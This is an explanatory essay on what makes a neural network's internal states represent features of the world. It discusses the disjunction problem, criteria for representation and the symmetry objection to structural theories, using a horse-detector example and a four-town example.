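# What Makes a Neural Network's Internal State Represent a Feature of the World

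## What it means for an internal state to represent something

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Researchers commonly say that an activation, or a combination of them, represents something, such as a vertical edge or the gender of a sentence's subject. Neuroscientists talk the same way about brains, and philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what would make such claims true. The argument matters for networks because researchers use these claims to explain a network's successes and errors.

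For each input, a layer with 1,000 units produces a list of 1,000 activations, one per unit. Researchers treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called activation space, in which each unit is an axis. A direction in this space is a weighted mixture of axes. To find how far an input lies along a direction, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products. With three units, for example, activations of 2, 1 and −1 and weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 give 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Early work on image classifiers looked for meaning in single units, such as one that responds to red. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the idea that each unit matches one property came into doubt as networks grew. Many researchers now suppose that a network spreads each property over many units, along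 directions almost at right angles to one another. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the mechanisms by which a trained network produces its outputs, and researchers in the field use "feature" for the basic items they hope to find.

The word "feature" can refer to something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, or to something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend separating the two with the philosophers' distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the vehicle is accurate. Editing a network can amplify, copy or delete a vehicle, but it doesn't change the thing in the world that the vehicle represents. Where and in what form a network stores a given content is a question about vehicles.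 It may have no uniform answer, since Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one network could contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Whether a model's states represent cities, or only the words that tend to surround city names, is a question about content.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes the vehicle of representation to be the whole pattern of activations that a layer produces across a task's inputs, rather than the activations for one input. This is because a single message carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, so someone who doesn't know when a lamp stays dark learns nothing from seeing it lit.

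Most philosophers hold that anything with content can be wrong. To misrepresent the world is to represent it as being some way it is not, which differs from failing to represent it at all. A map that puts a Toronto street in the wrong place misrepresents Toronto, whereas a blank sheet doesn't represent it at all. Harding makes the same distinction for neural networks. If a layer's activations carry no information about a property, the layer does not represent that property. The layer misrepresents an input when its activations generally carry information about the property but, on that input, lead later layers to process the input as though it had the property when it does not.

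The claim that an internal state represents horses raises two questions. The status question is whether the state is a representation at all, rather than just another number computed between input and output. The content question is why it represents horses rather than ponies, brown things or horse-shaped patches of pixels. Progress on one question need not bring progress on the other. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey. Yet *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that they still dispute whether the region's activity means something like "frog food" or something like "small moving object".

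### A horse detector and its errors

An example shows why it is hard to determine what an internal state represents. Suppose an image network processes 1,000 photographs, 400 of horses and 600 of cows, including 50 of cows in a field at dusk. One unit fires for 380 of the horses, 40 of the dusk cows, and nothing else. Most people would say its firing represents "horse". On that reading, the unit makes 60 errors, since it misses 20 horses and fires for 40 cows.

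The unit could also be read as representing "horse or cow at dusk", which describes 450 of the photographs. It fires for 420 of these and for no others. It misses the same 20 horses and ten cows at dusk, so this reading gives 30 errors. If the 420 photographs share a dark outline of a certain shape that none of the other 580 contains, a third reading, "picture with that outline", gives no errors.

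| Reading of the unit | Photographs covered | Silent when it should fire | Fires when it should be silent | Errors | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horse" | 400 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.65 bits |
| "horse or cow at dusk" | 450 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.82 bits |
| "picture with that outline" | 420 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 bits |

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is the uncertainty about whether the unit fires, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the photograph fits the reading. The unit fires 42 per cent of the time, which gives 0.98 bits of uncertainty, and knowing whether the photograph fits the outline reading removes all of it.

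By either measure "horse" comes last. The other readings fit better because they count the unit's responses to the 40 dusk cows, which looked like the plainest case of misrepresentation, as correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pressed this difficulty in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, then anything that regularly triggers it by mistake is added to its content with an "or", and responding to that thing no longer counts as an error. More data will not help, because another 1,000 photographs with the same mix would contain about as many dusk cows, and the unit would presumably fire for about as many of them. A contrived reading, such as a list of the 420 photographs by number, would fail on new photographs, but "horse or cow at dusk" would still predict the unit's behaviour better than "horse" does.

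The outline reading raises a related problem. A causal chain runs from the horse through reflected light to the pixels and the unit. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) repeats Fodor's point that causation alone does not determine which link in that chain is the content. Distal content, such as content about horses, concerns things in the world, while proximal content, such as content about outlines, concerns the inputs that carry information about those things. Proximal readings tend to fit the unit's responses better, because anything that goes wrong between the horse and the camera no longer counts as the unit's error.

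Landau and Keren direct the argument at the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large networks trained on different data come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. Two networks that both grouped cows at dusk with horses would score well on this comparison, and the score would not show whether they shared a concept or a mistake.

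*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the philosopher Petersen and the AI alignment researcher Wentworth, explains why misrepresentation is a problem for interpretability. Researchers looking for a network's horse vector usually look for one that is active when, and only when, horses are present. If the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, its real horse vector fails that test and seems to represent a jumble of unrelated things, even though the network is just sometimes wrong. Petersen and Wentworth suggest examining what training selected the vector for. This approach belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on its selected or designed function. Wentworth says the approach shows that an answer exists, though he doesn't necessarily think it is the right one.

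One reader proposed a test that doesn't depend on a state's history. Suppose a state that fires for horses also fires for a cow at night. On this test, the firing is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. If the system then gives even odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches, the state means "horse or cow at night", but if it confidently predicts a horse, it has made a mistake. This seems right as far as it goes, but it mostly postpones the question of what gives a state its content, since something must still make the later state a prediction of a horse. The test works best where the predictions are outputs that we can check against what comes next, such as a language model's guesses at the next word.

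Another reader suggested that some apparent errors in a model's representations may be errors of measurement. Interpretability researchers often extract features with an auxiliary network, and a "cat" feature that also responds to raccoons may be a by-product of how they trained that network, while the model's own cat detector works well. Later layers may also correct an earlier detector's errors, so that the model as a whole still gets the right answer. A more radical doubt was whether single components represent simple categories at all, since enough detectors for things like "horse or night cow or submarine", suitably arranged, could recognise every object without error.

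### Harding's three criteria

Harding imagines a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent or misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding offers three criteria, based on ideas widely shared by philosophers of cognitive science. For a pattern of activations to represent a property of an input, it must carry information about that property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property for some input.

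Each criterion has a test. To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations, and check whether it succeeds on new inputs. To test for use, they alter the activations so that probes can no longer predict the property but can still predict everything else, then check whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect. For example, suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the change removed information about singular and plural, the two probabilities should move closer to even. A shift from "is" to "was" would also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model had encoded grammatical number.

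To test for misrepresentation, one picks an input the system got wrong, pushes the activations towards the true label while changing as little else as possible, and checks whether performance improves. For BERT, that means pushing the activations for "waltzes" towards "noun" and checking whether the model now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

This last test helps us decide whether the horse unit represents "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk", which counting errors could not do. Suppose the network's task is to label each photograph "horse" or "no horse", and the later layers follow the unit. If the content is "horse", the unit's 40 firings for dusk cows are errors, and silencing it on those 40 photographs improves the labels. If the content is "horse or cow at dusk", the errors include the unit's silence for ten other dusk cows, but switching it on for those ten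 makes the network label ten more cows as horses. Because this supposed correction makes the labels worse, the test favours "horse".

The interventions favour "horse" over the disjunction "horse or cow at dusk" only because the task was to label horses. If the network's job had been to warn drivers on a road where horses roam all day and cows stray only at dusk, the same interventions would have favoured the disjunction. Harding accepts that the paper stipulates the task, so its notion of representation is relative to that task. This is fairly unproblematic for a classifier, because the engineers wrote the objective down. A language model is trained in several stages with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks nobody explicitly optimised it for, so there is more room for argument about which standard applies.

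Harding offers the criteria to philosophers as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions, but allows that practitioners could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient. Some already do, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who adopt the three criteria in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* as their account of when activations qualify as a representation.

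### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts something close to the information and use criteria but drops the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman treats four conditions as jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman does not say whether these conditions are also necessary.

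Yetman omits Harding's third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding defends it on the grounds that representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. Yetman responds that someone who uses a good map of Toronto in the ordinary way will reliably arrive, but someone who lines up the compass rose backwards will reliably get lost with the same map. Nor does an inaccurate map always lead to failure. If only the highways are right, it serves a driver who keeps to them as well as a perfect map would. Yetman concludes that because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything without the procedure that uses it, the possibility of error does not belong on a list meant to diagnose representation. A footnote adds that knowledge is a representational state even though, by definition, it cannot be false.

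The map cases are sound, but they seem to count against a stronger thesis than Harding's. The third criterion requires only that error be possible, and the highway map meets it because it is wrong about most of Toronto. The example does undermine the proposed test. Correcting the side streets would not help the highway driver, so the test would detect no misrepresentation even though the map contains plenty. Harding concedes that misrepresentation typically, though not always, harms performance. The problem also shrinks over a wider range of journeys, since some will leave the highway, and Yetman wants representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, not just one. In the backwards compass case, the fault lies in how the map is used, and the third criterion does not imply that every failure is a misrepresentation.

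The point about knowledge is weaker. On the usual view, a state counts as knowledge partly because the world is as the state has it. Had the world been different, the same state would have been a false belief, and that is all the possibility of error the criterion requires. (Philosophers who treat knowledge as a basic kind of mental state would resist this.)

The horse unit shows the problem with leaving out the third criterion. The unit carries information about horses and rather more about horses-or-dusk-cows, later layers use it, and the resulting behaviour is robust under either description. Yetman's conditions therefore appear to grant the unit both contents, although firing for a dusk cow is a mistake only under the first. The causal condition excludes some candidates, such as a map's information about the ink at the factory that printed it, which no one uses to navigate. But dusk cows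 do affect the network's output, so the condition doesn't exclude them. This doesn't harm Yetman's main project, which is to show that language models process representations instead of looking up memorised answers, and which stays neutral on what the representations are about. The third criterion may be unnecessary for deciding whether a state is a representation, but deciding what the state represents requires that criterion or another that serves the same purpose.

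### Information, usability and use

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a unit and still disagree about whether it represents anything, because one has a stricter standard for what counts as representation. *Use and usability*, written by researchers from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts existing practice into three levels.

At level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. By this definition, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and every hidden layer of a network represents the input. Machine learning researchers often use the word this way. Harding calls this the thinner use of the word, in which "representation" is a synonym for "intermediate activation".

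Level 2 also requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. Information can meet one of these conditions without the other. The retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes much more processing. A rat's brain may hold the texture of a maze's walls in a readable form even though the rat doesn't need it. A typical level 2 study checks whether a simple decoder, usually one that takes a weighted sum of the activations, can recover a property. Success shows that the rest of the system could use the information, but level 3 requires that the state actually make a difference downstream. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons may carry information about the motion of particular dots, but only those that contribute to the judgement count at level 3. Researchers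 identify these neurons by interfering with them and checking whether the judgement changes.

The levels also differ in how they treat error. People wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes reach to the wrong side of a cup. Their visual states still depend on the scene as tightly as anyone else's, so level 1 gives no ground for saying that those states misrepresent it. The disjunction problem reappears here. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If outlets activate the brain's face area, then at level 1 the area represents "face or outlet" and is correct in both cases. At level 2, a researcher can suppose that the area serves the task of finding other people, which makes the response to the outlet an error. But the researcher has chosen that task, and Baker and colleagues say that level 2 cannot settle a dispute over which task is the relevant one. At level 3,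 a researcher starts from an observed mistake, such as a hand closing on empty air, and looks for the internal state that had the effect a solid object would have had.

At level 1, the horse unit represents horses, "horses or cows at dusk", and outlines, all at once. At level 2, it represents horses once someone has decided that horses are what matters. At level 3, we don't know whether it represents anything until someone intervenes on it. Even then, as with the frog, proof that the unit has a causal role may not settle what it represents.

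Baker and colleagues stress that higher levels are not better than lower ones. A person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has an internal state that does not yet contribute to their understanding. Level 3 would therefore exclude that state, though it may matter a good deal to how they learn the language. Problems arise when a single argument switches between levels. Landau and Keren find such a switch in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which measures representations in the engineering sense but draws a conclusion, that models recover the structure of reality, that requires the philosophical sense.

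Usage also varies outside machine learning. *What are we talking about?* reports that brain and cognitive scientists use "representation" for anything from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a full offline model of the world. At a computational neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to place a sticker on a grid to show the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. The answers were spread across the grid. Some people thought at level 3 and published at level 2, or thought at level 2 and published at level 1, but no one published at a higher level than they thought at. This was an informal poll of whoever stopped by, but it suggests that researchers often mean more by "represents" than the evidence in their papers can support.

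## The symmetry objection to picture and structural theories

An old theory holds that one thing represents another because the two share a structure. A street map, for example, represents a town because its lines are arranged like the town's streets. The theory appeals to people who study neural networks because activation patterns are sometimes arranged like the things they seem to be about. But sharing a structure is symmetric, so the theory implies that the town also represents the map, which nobody believes.

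### The picture theory of the *Tractatus*

The best-known structural theory is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (published in English in 1922). Speaks (2007), in *The picture theory of representation*, illustrates it with model cars used in a traffic court to show how an accident happened. Each model stands for a real car, and the arrangement of the models represents the real cars as arranged in the same way. Wittgenstein held that a picture can depict something, correctly or incorrectly, only if the two share what he called pictorial form. If someone puts a model car on the wrong side of the model road, the display is false but still has a meaning, because it shows a possible situation with the same structure as the display.

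Wittgenstein extended the theory to sentences. Words stand for objects, and the way the words combine represents the way the objects combine. Since a sentence doesn't look like its subject, the shared structure has to be more abstract than a spatial layout. Wittgenstein compared it to the structure shared by a symphony, its score and the groove on a gramophone record. The three look nothing alike, but a musician can use a rule to get the symphony from the score, and the same rule to work back from the symphony to the score.

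The comparison already raises a difficulty, because shared structure gives no reason to call one thing the symbol and the other the thing symbolised. According to Watson's *The Picture Theory*, Bertrand Russell's introduction to the book presents Wittgenstein's problem as that of finding what relation one fact must bear to another to be capable of symbolising it. On this view, a sentence is also a fact, namely that certain words stand in a certain order. The relation therefore holds between two facts with the same structure, and the rule of translation runs in both directions.

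Pictures in the *Tractatus* have more than structure, because their elements stand for objects. Structure cannot explain how a particular model comes to stand for a particular car. Wittgenstein suggested that names become connected to objects through the use of sentences containing those names. Speaks thinks this partly explains why names stand for objects and not the other way round, since nobody uses the objects in sentences. It leaves open why a given sentence has one rule of translation rather than another, and Wittgenstein spent much of his later work on that question.

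### Searle, Goodman and the source of the objection

The symmetry objection says that if a sentence means a fact by sharing its structure, the fact should equally mean the sentence. It is attributed to the philosopher John Searle, but only second-hand. In Simply Charly's *John Searle's Philosophical Investigations Into Joyce's Logic of Language*, an interview about Wittgenstein whose title mistakenly names Joyce, Searle summarises the picture theory as an isomorphism, or match of structure, between sentence and fact. He then says that Wittgenstein came to reject the question the theory was meant to answer, because language has no single essence. He does not mention symmetry there or in *Semiotics as a Theory of Representation*, where he calls resemblance essential to pictures and says that language is special because of the commitments speakers make.

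Nelson Goodman made the symmetry objection in *Languages of Art* (1968), against the idea that pictures represent by resembling. He pointed out that everything resembles itself as closely as anything could, but hardly anything represents itself. The Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, yet he does not represent the portrait. Cars off the same assembly line resemble one another more closely than any painting resembles its sitter, and none of them is a picture of another.

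Goodman concluded that the core of pictorial representation is denotation, the relation between a label and what it labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005) explains that he treated pictures as labels in a system of symbols, much as words are. On this view, pictures of unicorns are labels that apply to nothing. They are harder for a resemblance theory to explain, because there are no unicorns for them to resemble. Denotation also runs in only one direction, as representation does, since a label applies to a thing but the thing doesn't apply to the label. But this is closer to naming the direction than explaining it. To explain why an activation pattern is about a horse, a philosopher would also have to explain what makes the pattern a label.

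### The argument in formal terms

Take a set A whose items stand in some relation R, and a set B whose items stand in a relation S. An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing f of the items in A with the items in B such that, for any a and b in A,

R(a, b) holds if and only if S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

For the model cars, R might be "is behind" on the table and S "was behind" on the road. For any x and y in B with partners a and b in A, S(x, y) holds if and only if R(a, b) holds. This is the original condition with its two sides swapped, so the inverse of an isomorphism is also an isomorphism. Everything is isomorphic to itself, because pairing each item with itself meets the condition. Two isomorphisms can also be chained to make another, so two prints of the same map, each isomorphic to the town, are isomorphic to each other.

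Isomorphism is not enough for representation. If it were, the models would represent the accident because the two are isomorphic, but the same reasoning would lead to three false conclusions: that the accident represents the models, that the accident represents itself, and that one print of the map represents the other.

The argument requires only that one thing can sometimes represent another without being represented by it. That is enough to show that a theory on which all representation is symmetric is mistaken. Some representation is symmetric, as when two postcards each carry the sentence "The other card is blue", and a sentence can even be about itself, as "This sentence has five words" is.

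Replacing structure with information doesn't remove the symmetry, because the mutual information I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X). For the horse unit, learning whether a photograph shows a horse reduces our uncertainty about whether the unit fires by 0.65 bits. Learning whether the unit fired reduces our uncertainty about whether the photograph shows a horse from 0.97 bits to 0.32, also by 0.65 bits. So if the unit represents the horse, as Harding's criteria might allow, the direction of that relation must come from the criteria that concern use and error. Most scores for comparing two networks are also symmetric.

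### Four towns and four activation patterns

Imagine four towns on a road that runs from west to east: Ashby at 0 km, Barton at 10, Corley at 30 and Denham at 60. A language model produces a different activation pattern for each town's name. Along one direction in activation space, the patterns score 0, 1, 3 and 6, in the same order as the towns. A researcher who pairs each pattern with the town whose name produced it will find that the scores match the towns' positions exactly, at 10 km per unit.

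The towns match the patterns just as perfectly. If the match alone showed that the patterns represent the towns, it would also show that the towns represent the patterns.

Besides structure, the researcher relied on the fact that a certain name produced a certain pattern. Without that fact, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the patterns with the towns, and how many of them fit depends on what we require to match.

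| What has to match | Pairings that fit, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Spacing, at any scale | 1 |
| Order, with "lower score" matched to "further west" | 1 |
| Order, with "lower score" matched to "further west" or "further east" | 2 |
| Which items are neighbours | 2 |
| Any relation we care to define | 24 |

The second pairing in the third and fourth rows reverses the original, giving Denham the lowest score and Ashby the highest. The order of the scores does not determine whether low means west or east. Spacing does exclude the reversed pairing, because it would match the scores 0 and 1 with Denham and Corley, which are 30 km apart, not 10. But the same spacing would fit any other road with four towns and gaps in the ratio 1:2:3. Adding more structure reduces the number of pairings that fit, but the inverse of any pairing that fits will also fit.

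The last row is the most damaging. We can pair the patterns with the towns at random, giving Ashby the pattern with score 3, Barton 0, Corley 6 and Denham 1. We can then define a relation V that holds between two patterns when the first pattern's town is west of the second's. V consists of the six ordered pairs (3, 0), (3, 6), (3, 1), (0, 6), (0, 1) and (6, 1). It matches "is west of" perfectly because we copied it from the towns. The same method works for any four items, including coffee cups. Four items form 16 ordered pairs, counting each item with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair. There are therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations on the four items, and 24 of them put the items in a row.

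The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection against Russell in 1928. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. On his view, we know that some relation among physical events has the same structure as a relation among our perceptions. Newman replied that if any relation counts, one with that structure will always exist, provided there are enough events. We would then learn from Russell's claim only how many things are in the physical world.

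Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates Newman's objection with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London. Even before the Survey of India drew its maps, the pebbles corresponded in structure to India's settlements, mountains and rivers under some mapping. Newman's objection is that such matches are too common to be informative. This is separate from the symmetry objection, that a match of structure has no direction, and a theory that uses structure to explain representation has to deal with both.

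A free choice of pairing also makes error impossible. Suppose the model confused Barton and Corley, so that "Barton" produced the pattern with score 3 and "Corley" the one with score 1. We would naturally say that it had them in the wrong order. But we could also say that the pattern for the word "Barton" represents Corley and the pattern for "Corley" represents Barton, and then the model has made no mistake. The second reading is the better fit, just as "picture with that outline" was a better fit than "horse". To count the order as a mistake, we need something other than fit to connect the pattern for "Barton" with Barton.

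A defender of fit could say that a few errors only slightly worsen the best match, as when one slides a transparent map over the ground until most of it lines up. In the post *Teleosemantics!*, Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises the case of a blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes they are in London. Their mental map of their surroundings may be detailed and yet wrong in every detail. Years of more accurate beliefs might still anchor the map to the right places, but Demski doubts that those beliefs must always outweigh the errors. Demski also objects that the meaning of one corner of the map would depend on every other corner. If someone who had no other paper wrote a love letter across the map, the letter would complicate the meaning of the streets.

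### Mappings that run only one way

The formal argument assumed that the items pair off one to one, but not every structural match pairs them this way. Shea defines structural correspondence with a function that may send several vehicles to the same thing in the world. Suppose the language model has two patterns with equal scores for each town, one for English text and one for French. This match is not symmetric, because the eight patterns map onto the four towns, but no function maps the towns back onto the patterns. Such a function would have to send Ashby to two patterns at once.

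But the direction of the mapping is a poor guide to the direction of representation. An atlas may use one dot for a town of 10,000 houses, so the many-to-one mapping runs from the world to the paper. If the side with more items always represented the side with fewer, the houses would represent the dot. The opposite rule gets the atlas right but implies that the four towns represent the eight patterns. Neither rule gives an answer for the original four patterns, which match the towns one to one and are no worse candidates for representing them.

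Another way to break the symmetry is to weaken "if and only if". Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* defines two structures as similar if every related pair in the vehicle corresponds to a related pair in the target, whether or not the reverse holds. If we relate the patterns by "is the next one down from", which holds for three pairs, and the towns by "is west of", which holds for six, the patterns are similar to the towns, but the towns are not similar to the patterns. If we instead relate the patterns by "scores lower than", which holds for six pairs, and the towns by "is the next town west of", which holds for three, the towns are similar to the patterns, but the patterns are not similar to the towns. The direction of the similarity therefore depends on which relations we choose.

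### Intended resemblance

Many defenders of resemblance would say that Goodman refuted a theory they do not hold. The philosopher Ben Blumson defends the commonsense view that pictures represent by resemblance, but adds a role for intention. A painter intends viewers to notice that the canvas looks like the Duke of Wellington and to think of him partly for that reason. The Duke looks just as much like the canvas, but nobody presented him to an audience intending them to recognise a canvas. Resemblance explains how the picture conveys its subject, and the painter's intention explains why the canvas represents the Duke and not the reverse. The intention also determines which resemblances matter, since the painter means viewers to notice the shape of the nose and to ignore the fact that man and canvas both weigh more than a kilogram.

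This seems a good reply for portraits, maps and model cars. Searle similarly distinguishes things that refer beyond themselves because of human intentions from mere indicators, such as the spots that are a sign of measles. The reply is much less useful for activation patterns and brain states. No engineer chose the pattern for Barton or intended anyone to recognise a town by it. More seriously, an intention to make people think of the Duke is already about the Duke, so it cannot explain how anything comes to be about something. Demski makes this objection to comparing beliefs with maps. A map gets its meaning from the people who write and read it, and they can give it meaning only because they have beliefs. If those beliefs were maps too, they would need further readers.

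### Resemblance that a system exploits

Instead of relying on a reader, Shea argues that a structural correspondence can contribute to content only if the system is in a position to exploit it. The system's later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. The corresponding things in the world, and the relation among them, must also matter to the tasks the system performs. A task here is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise.

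Vervet monkeys' alarm calls fail the first requirement. The monkeys have one call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are usually higher than snakes, so we can define a relation on the three calls that matches "is higher than". But a vervet that hears the eagle call reacts to the sound of that call, which is good evidence of an eagle, without comparing it with the other two. The correspondence exists, as Newman's objection implies, but it makes no difference to what the monkeys do.

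The rat's hippocampus, by contrast, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is at a particular location. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring locations become connected, so activity in one tends to trigger activity in the next. The rat can later use these connections to find a short route to a place where it once found food. Co-activation between cells corresponds to nearness between locations, and this correspondence helps explain how the rat reaches the food from many different starting points. The colours of the cell bodies might also correspond to something in the maze, but nothing in the rat's brain responds to those colours. Shea treats a correspondence that the system exploits in this way as sufficient for content when it directly explains how the system performs its tasks.

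The four towns show how this deals with both problems. Suppose that later layers of the language model plan journeys by subtracting one pattern's score from another's, producing "go east" if the result is positive and "go west" if it is negative. The relation on the patterns is then the difference in score, because the later layers respond to that difference and not to the random relation V from the previous example. Someone who follows the directions will arrive only if higher scores correspond to towns further east, which excludes the reversed pairing. Representation also has a direction here, from patterns to towns, because the model uses the patterns to get people to towns and the towns make no comparable use of their positions.

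Suppose instead that the later layers had memorised an answer for each pair of towns and looked it up by which two patterns were present. The patterns might still lie in a row, and a researcher who looked only at the row could not tell the two models apart. In the second model, as with the vervets, the row would play no part in producing the answer. Neuroscientists likewise disagree about the significance of the layout of neurons in the primary visual cortex, which follows the layout of the retina. Shea says a central issue is whether later processing is sensitive to where the neurons lie.

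The philosophers Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, as Facchin reports, argue that resemblance still helps explain a system's success even when exploitation is also required. If a vehicle guides a system's actions by its structural similarity to a target, then making the similarity worse reduces the system's chance of success, and making it better increases that chance, so the similarity is a cause of success. In the journey-planning model, the failures would depend on which part of the map was damaged. Swapping the patterns for Barton and Corley would send a traveller from one to the other in the wrong direction, but would leave directions from Ashby to Denham intact.

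Exploitation alone does not determine which things the structure is about, since a road elsewhere with gaps in the same ratio would match equally well. Shea therefore relies on a second relation, the information that each place cell's firing carries about where the rat is while it is moving. This connects the cells to the locations in one particular maze. He calls the convergence of the two relations an important source of determinate content. Combining the relations would also allow for error in the language model that confused Barton with Corley, because the words would connect each pattern to a town and the scores would then put the two towns in the wrong order.

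### The side that someone or something fitted to the other

Demski asks why a map is about the territory and not the reverse, given that mutual information is symmetric, and answers that some process optimised the map to fit the territory. A surveyor who finds a mismatch between a map and a river changes the map, not the river. More generally, on this account, a symbol means whatever some process optimised it to reflect accurately. The account is a form of teleosemantics. Unlike the version based on intention, it does not require a mind at the start, because the process could be evolution or training.

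The proposal gives the right direction of representation for the four patterns, because training changed the model's weights, and therefore the patterns, but didn't change Ashby's location. The proposal also helps with false beliefs, because a process can optimise something for accuracy and still fail to make it accurate.

The rule that the representation is the side optimised to fit the other has more trouble when people change the world to fit the symbol. Builders who find a mismatch between a plan and a half-finished house usually alter the house. The house is then the side optimised to fit, but the plan still represents the house, not the other way round. Demski notes that changing either side can improve the fit, and answers that the map is the part under selection. That answer works for maps but not for plans, so the rule needs another clause for instructions, orders and goals.

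A theory based on fit also needs to say what kind of fit counts. Natural selection may adjust a caterpillar's colouring to match the local twigs, so that the colour carries information about them, but it would be odd to say that the caterpillar's skin is about twigs. Demski's definition of fit could exclude this case because it requires that the information can be decoded through a specific intended correspondence, such as a language, but then the word "intended" needs explaining. Shea's account can exclude it more easily, because nothing in the caterpillar reads its skin to find out about twigs. This suggests that a history of optimisation is not enough for representation unless a system also uses the result.

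### Whether brains contain structural representations

The exploitation reply protects structural theories from the charge that they make everything a representation by making structural representations harder to find. Facchin argues that nobody has found any in brains. He is criticizing philosophers who hold that neural representations are map-like or model-like structures and working parts of the brain's mechanisms. If they are parts, he says, we should be able to observe them.

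He uses Gładziejewski's four conditions for structural representation. A vehicle carries a structural representation if it is structurally similar to its target, if that similarity guides the system's actions towards the target, if it can do so when the system is not in contact with the target, and if the system can detect the errors that result. A road map meets all four. Its layout matches the roads, drivers steer by it, they can plan a trip with it at home, and they discover it is wrong when it sends them the wrong way.

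Facchin's definition of similarity allows many kinds of matching, but one part of the vehicle cannot stand for several parts of the target, as a single dot on a map cannot stand for both Paris and Rome. The vehicle must also represent a given relation in the same way throughout, so a map that showed some distances by spacing and others by the darkness of the dots would not qualify. He examines the responses of single neurons, the layout of neurons across the brain's surface, and activation spaces, and concludes that none meets these conditions. The philosophers he criticises must therefore give up either neural representations or the demand that explanations identify the parts of a mechanism.

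This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Shea's account of the rat. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as one part of a vehicle. If a single cell fired at two places in a maze, it would be like the dot for Paris and Rome, and a one-to-one mapping from cells to places would fail. But the pattern across many cells could still differ between the two places, so a mapping from patterns to places might succeed. The paper is a preprint that was still under review, and a single clear counterexample would overturn its strong negative conclusion. Its conclusion about activation spaces is still relevant to artificial networks, where researchers look for map-like structure in the same kind of space. These researchers can at least test whether later layers respond to a relation, since they can change any activation.

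Facchin also makes a distinction that helps with the symmetry objection. Similarity may determine how a vehicle represents its target without making it a representation of that target. A street map's layout determines how it shows the streets, but it is presumably a map of those streets because of the social practices of making and using it. Facchin claims that the content of a structural representation is never disjunctive, because each part of the vehicle corresponds to exactly one part of the target. This is right once someone has fixed the mapping and the relations, but similarity alone does not fix them, as the 24 pairings show.

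### Sufficient or necessary

The symmetry objection refutes the claim that resemblance is sufficient for representation, whether resemblance means likeness, isomorphism or shared information. Newman's objection also refutes the structural version of the claim. Appealing to one-way mappings does not avoid these objections. The better replies all add an intention, a use or a history of optimisation to the resemblance, and giving any of them means accepting that resemblance alone is not enough.

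The objection does not refute the claim that resemblance is necessary for representation, because a relation that is not symmetric can require one that is. Teaching, for example, is not symmetric, but it requires a language that teacher and pupil share, and sharing a language is symmetric. Wittgenstein could therefore have accepted the objection and still held that every picture must share a form with what it depicts.

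There are two other reasons to doubt that resemblance is necessary for representation. Speaks points out that if a picture must share its structure with a possible situation, no picture can show anything impossible, yet people seem able to represent the claim that 2 + 2 = 5. The vervets' eagle call also warns other monkeys about eagles without resembling eagles in any way that the monkeys use. By Newman's argument, any three noises would match the three predators under some relation, so a resemblance requirement weak enough for the alarm calls to meet would be one that everything meets.

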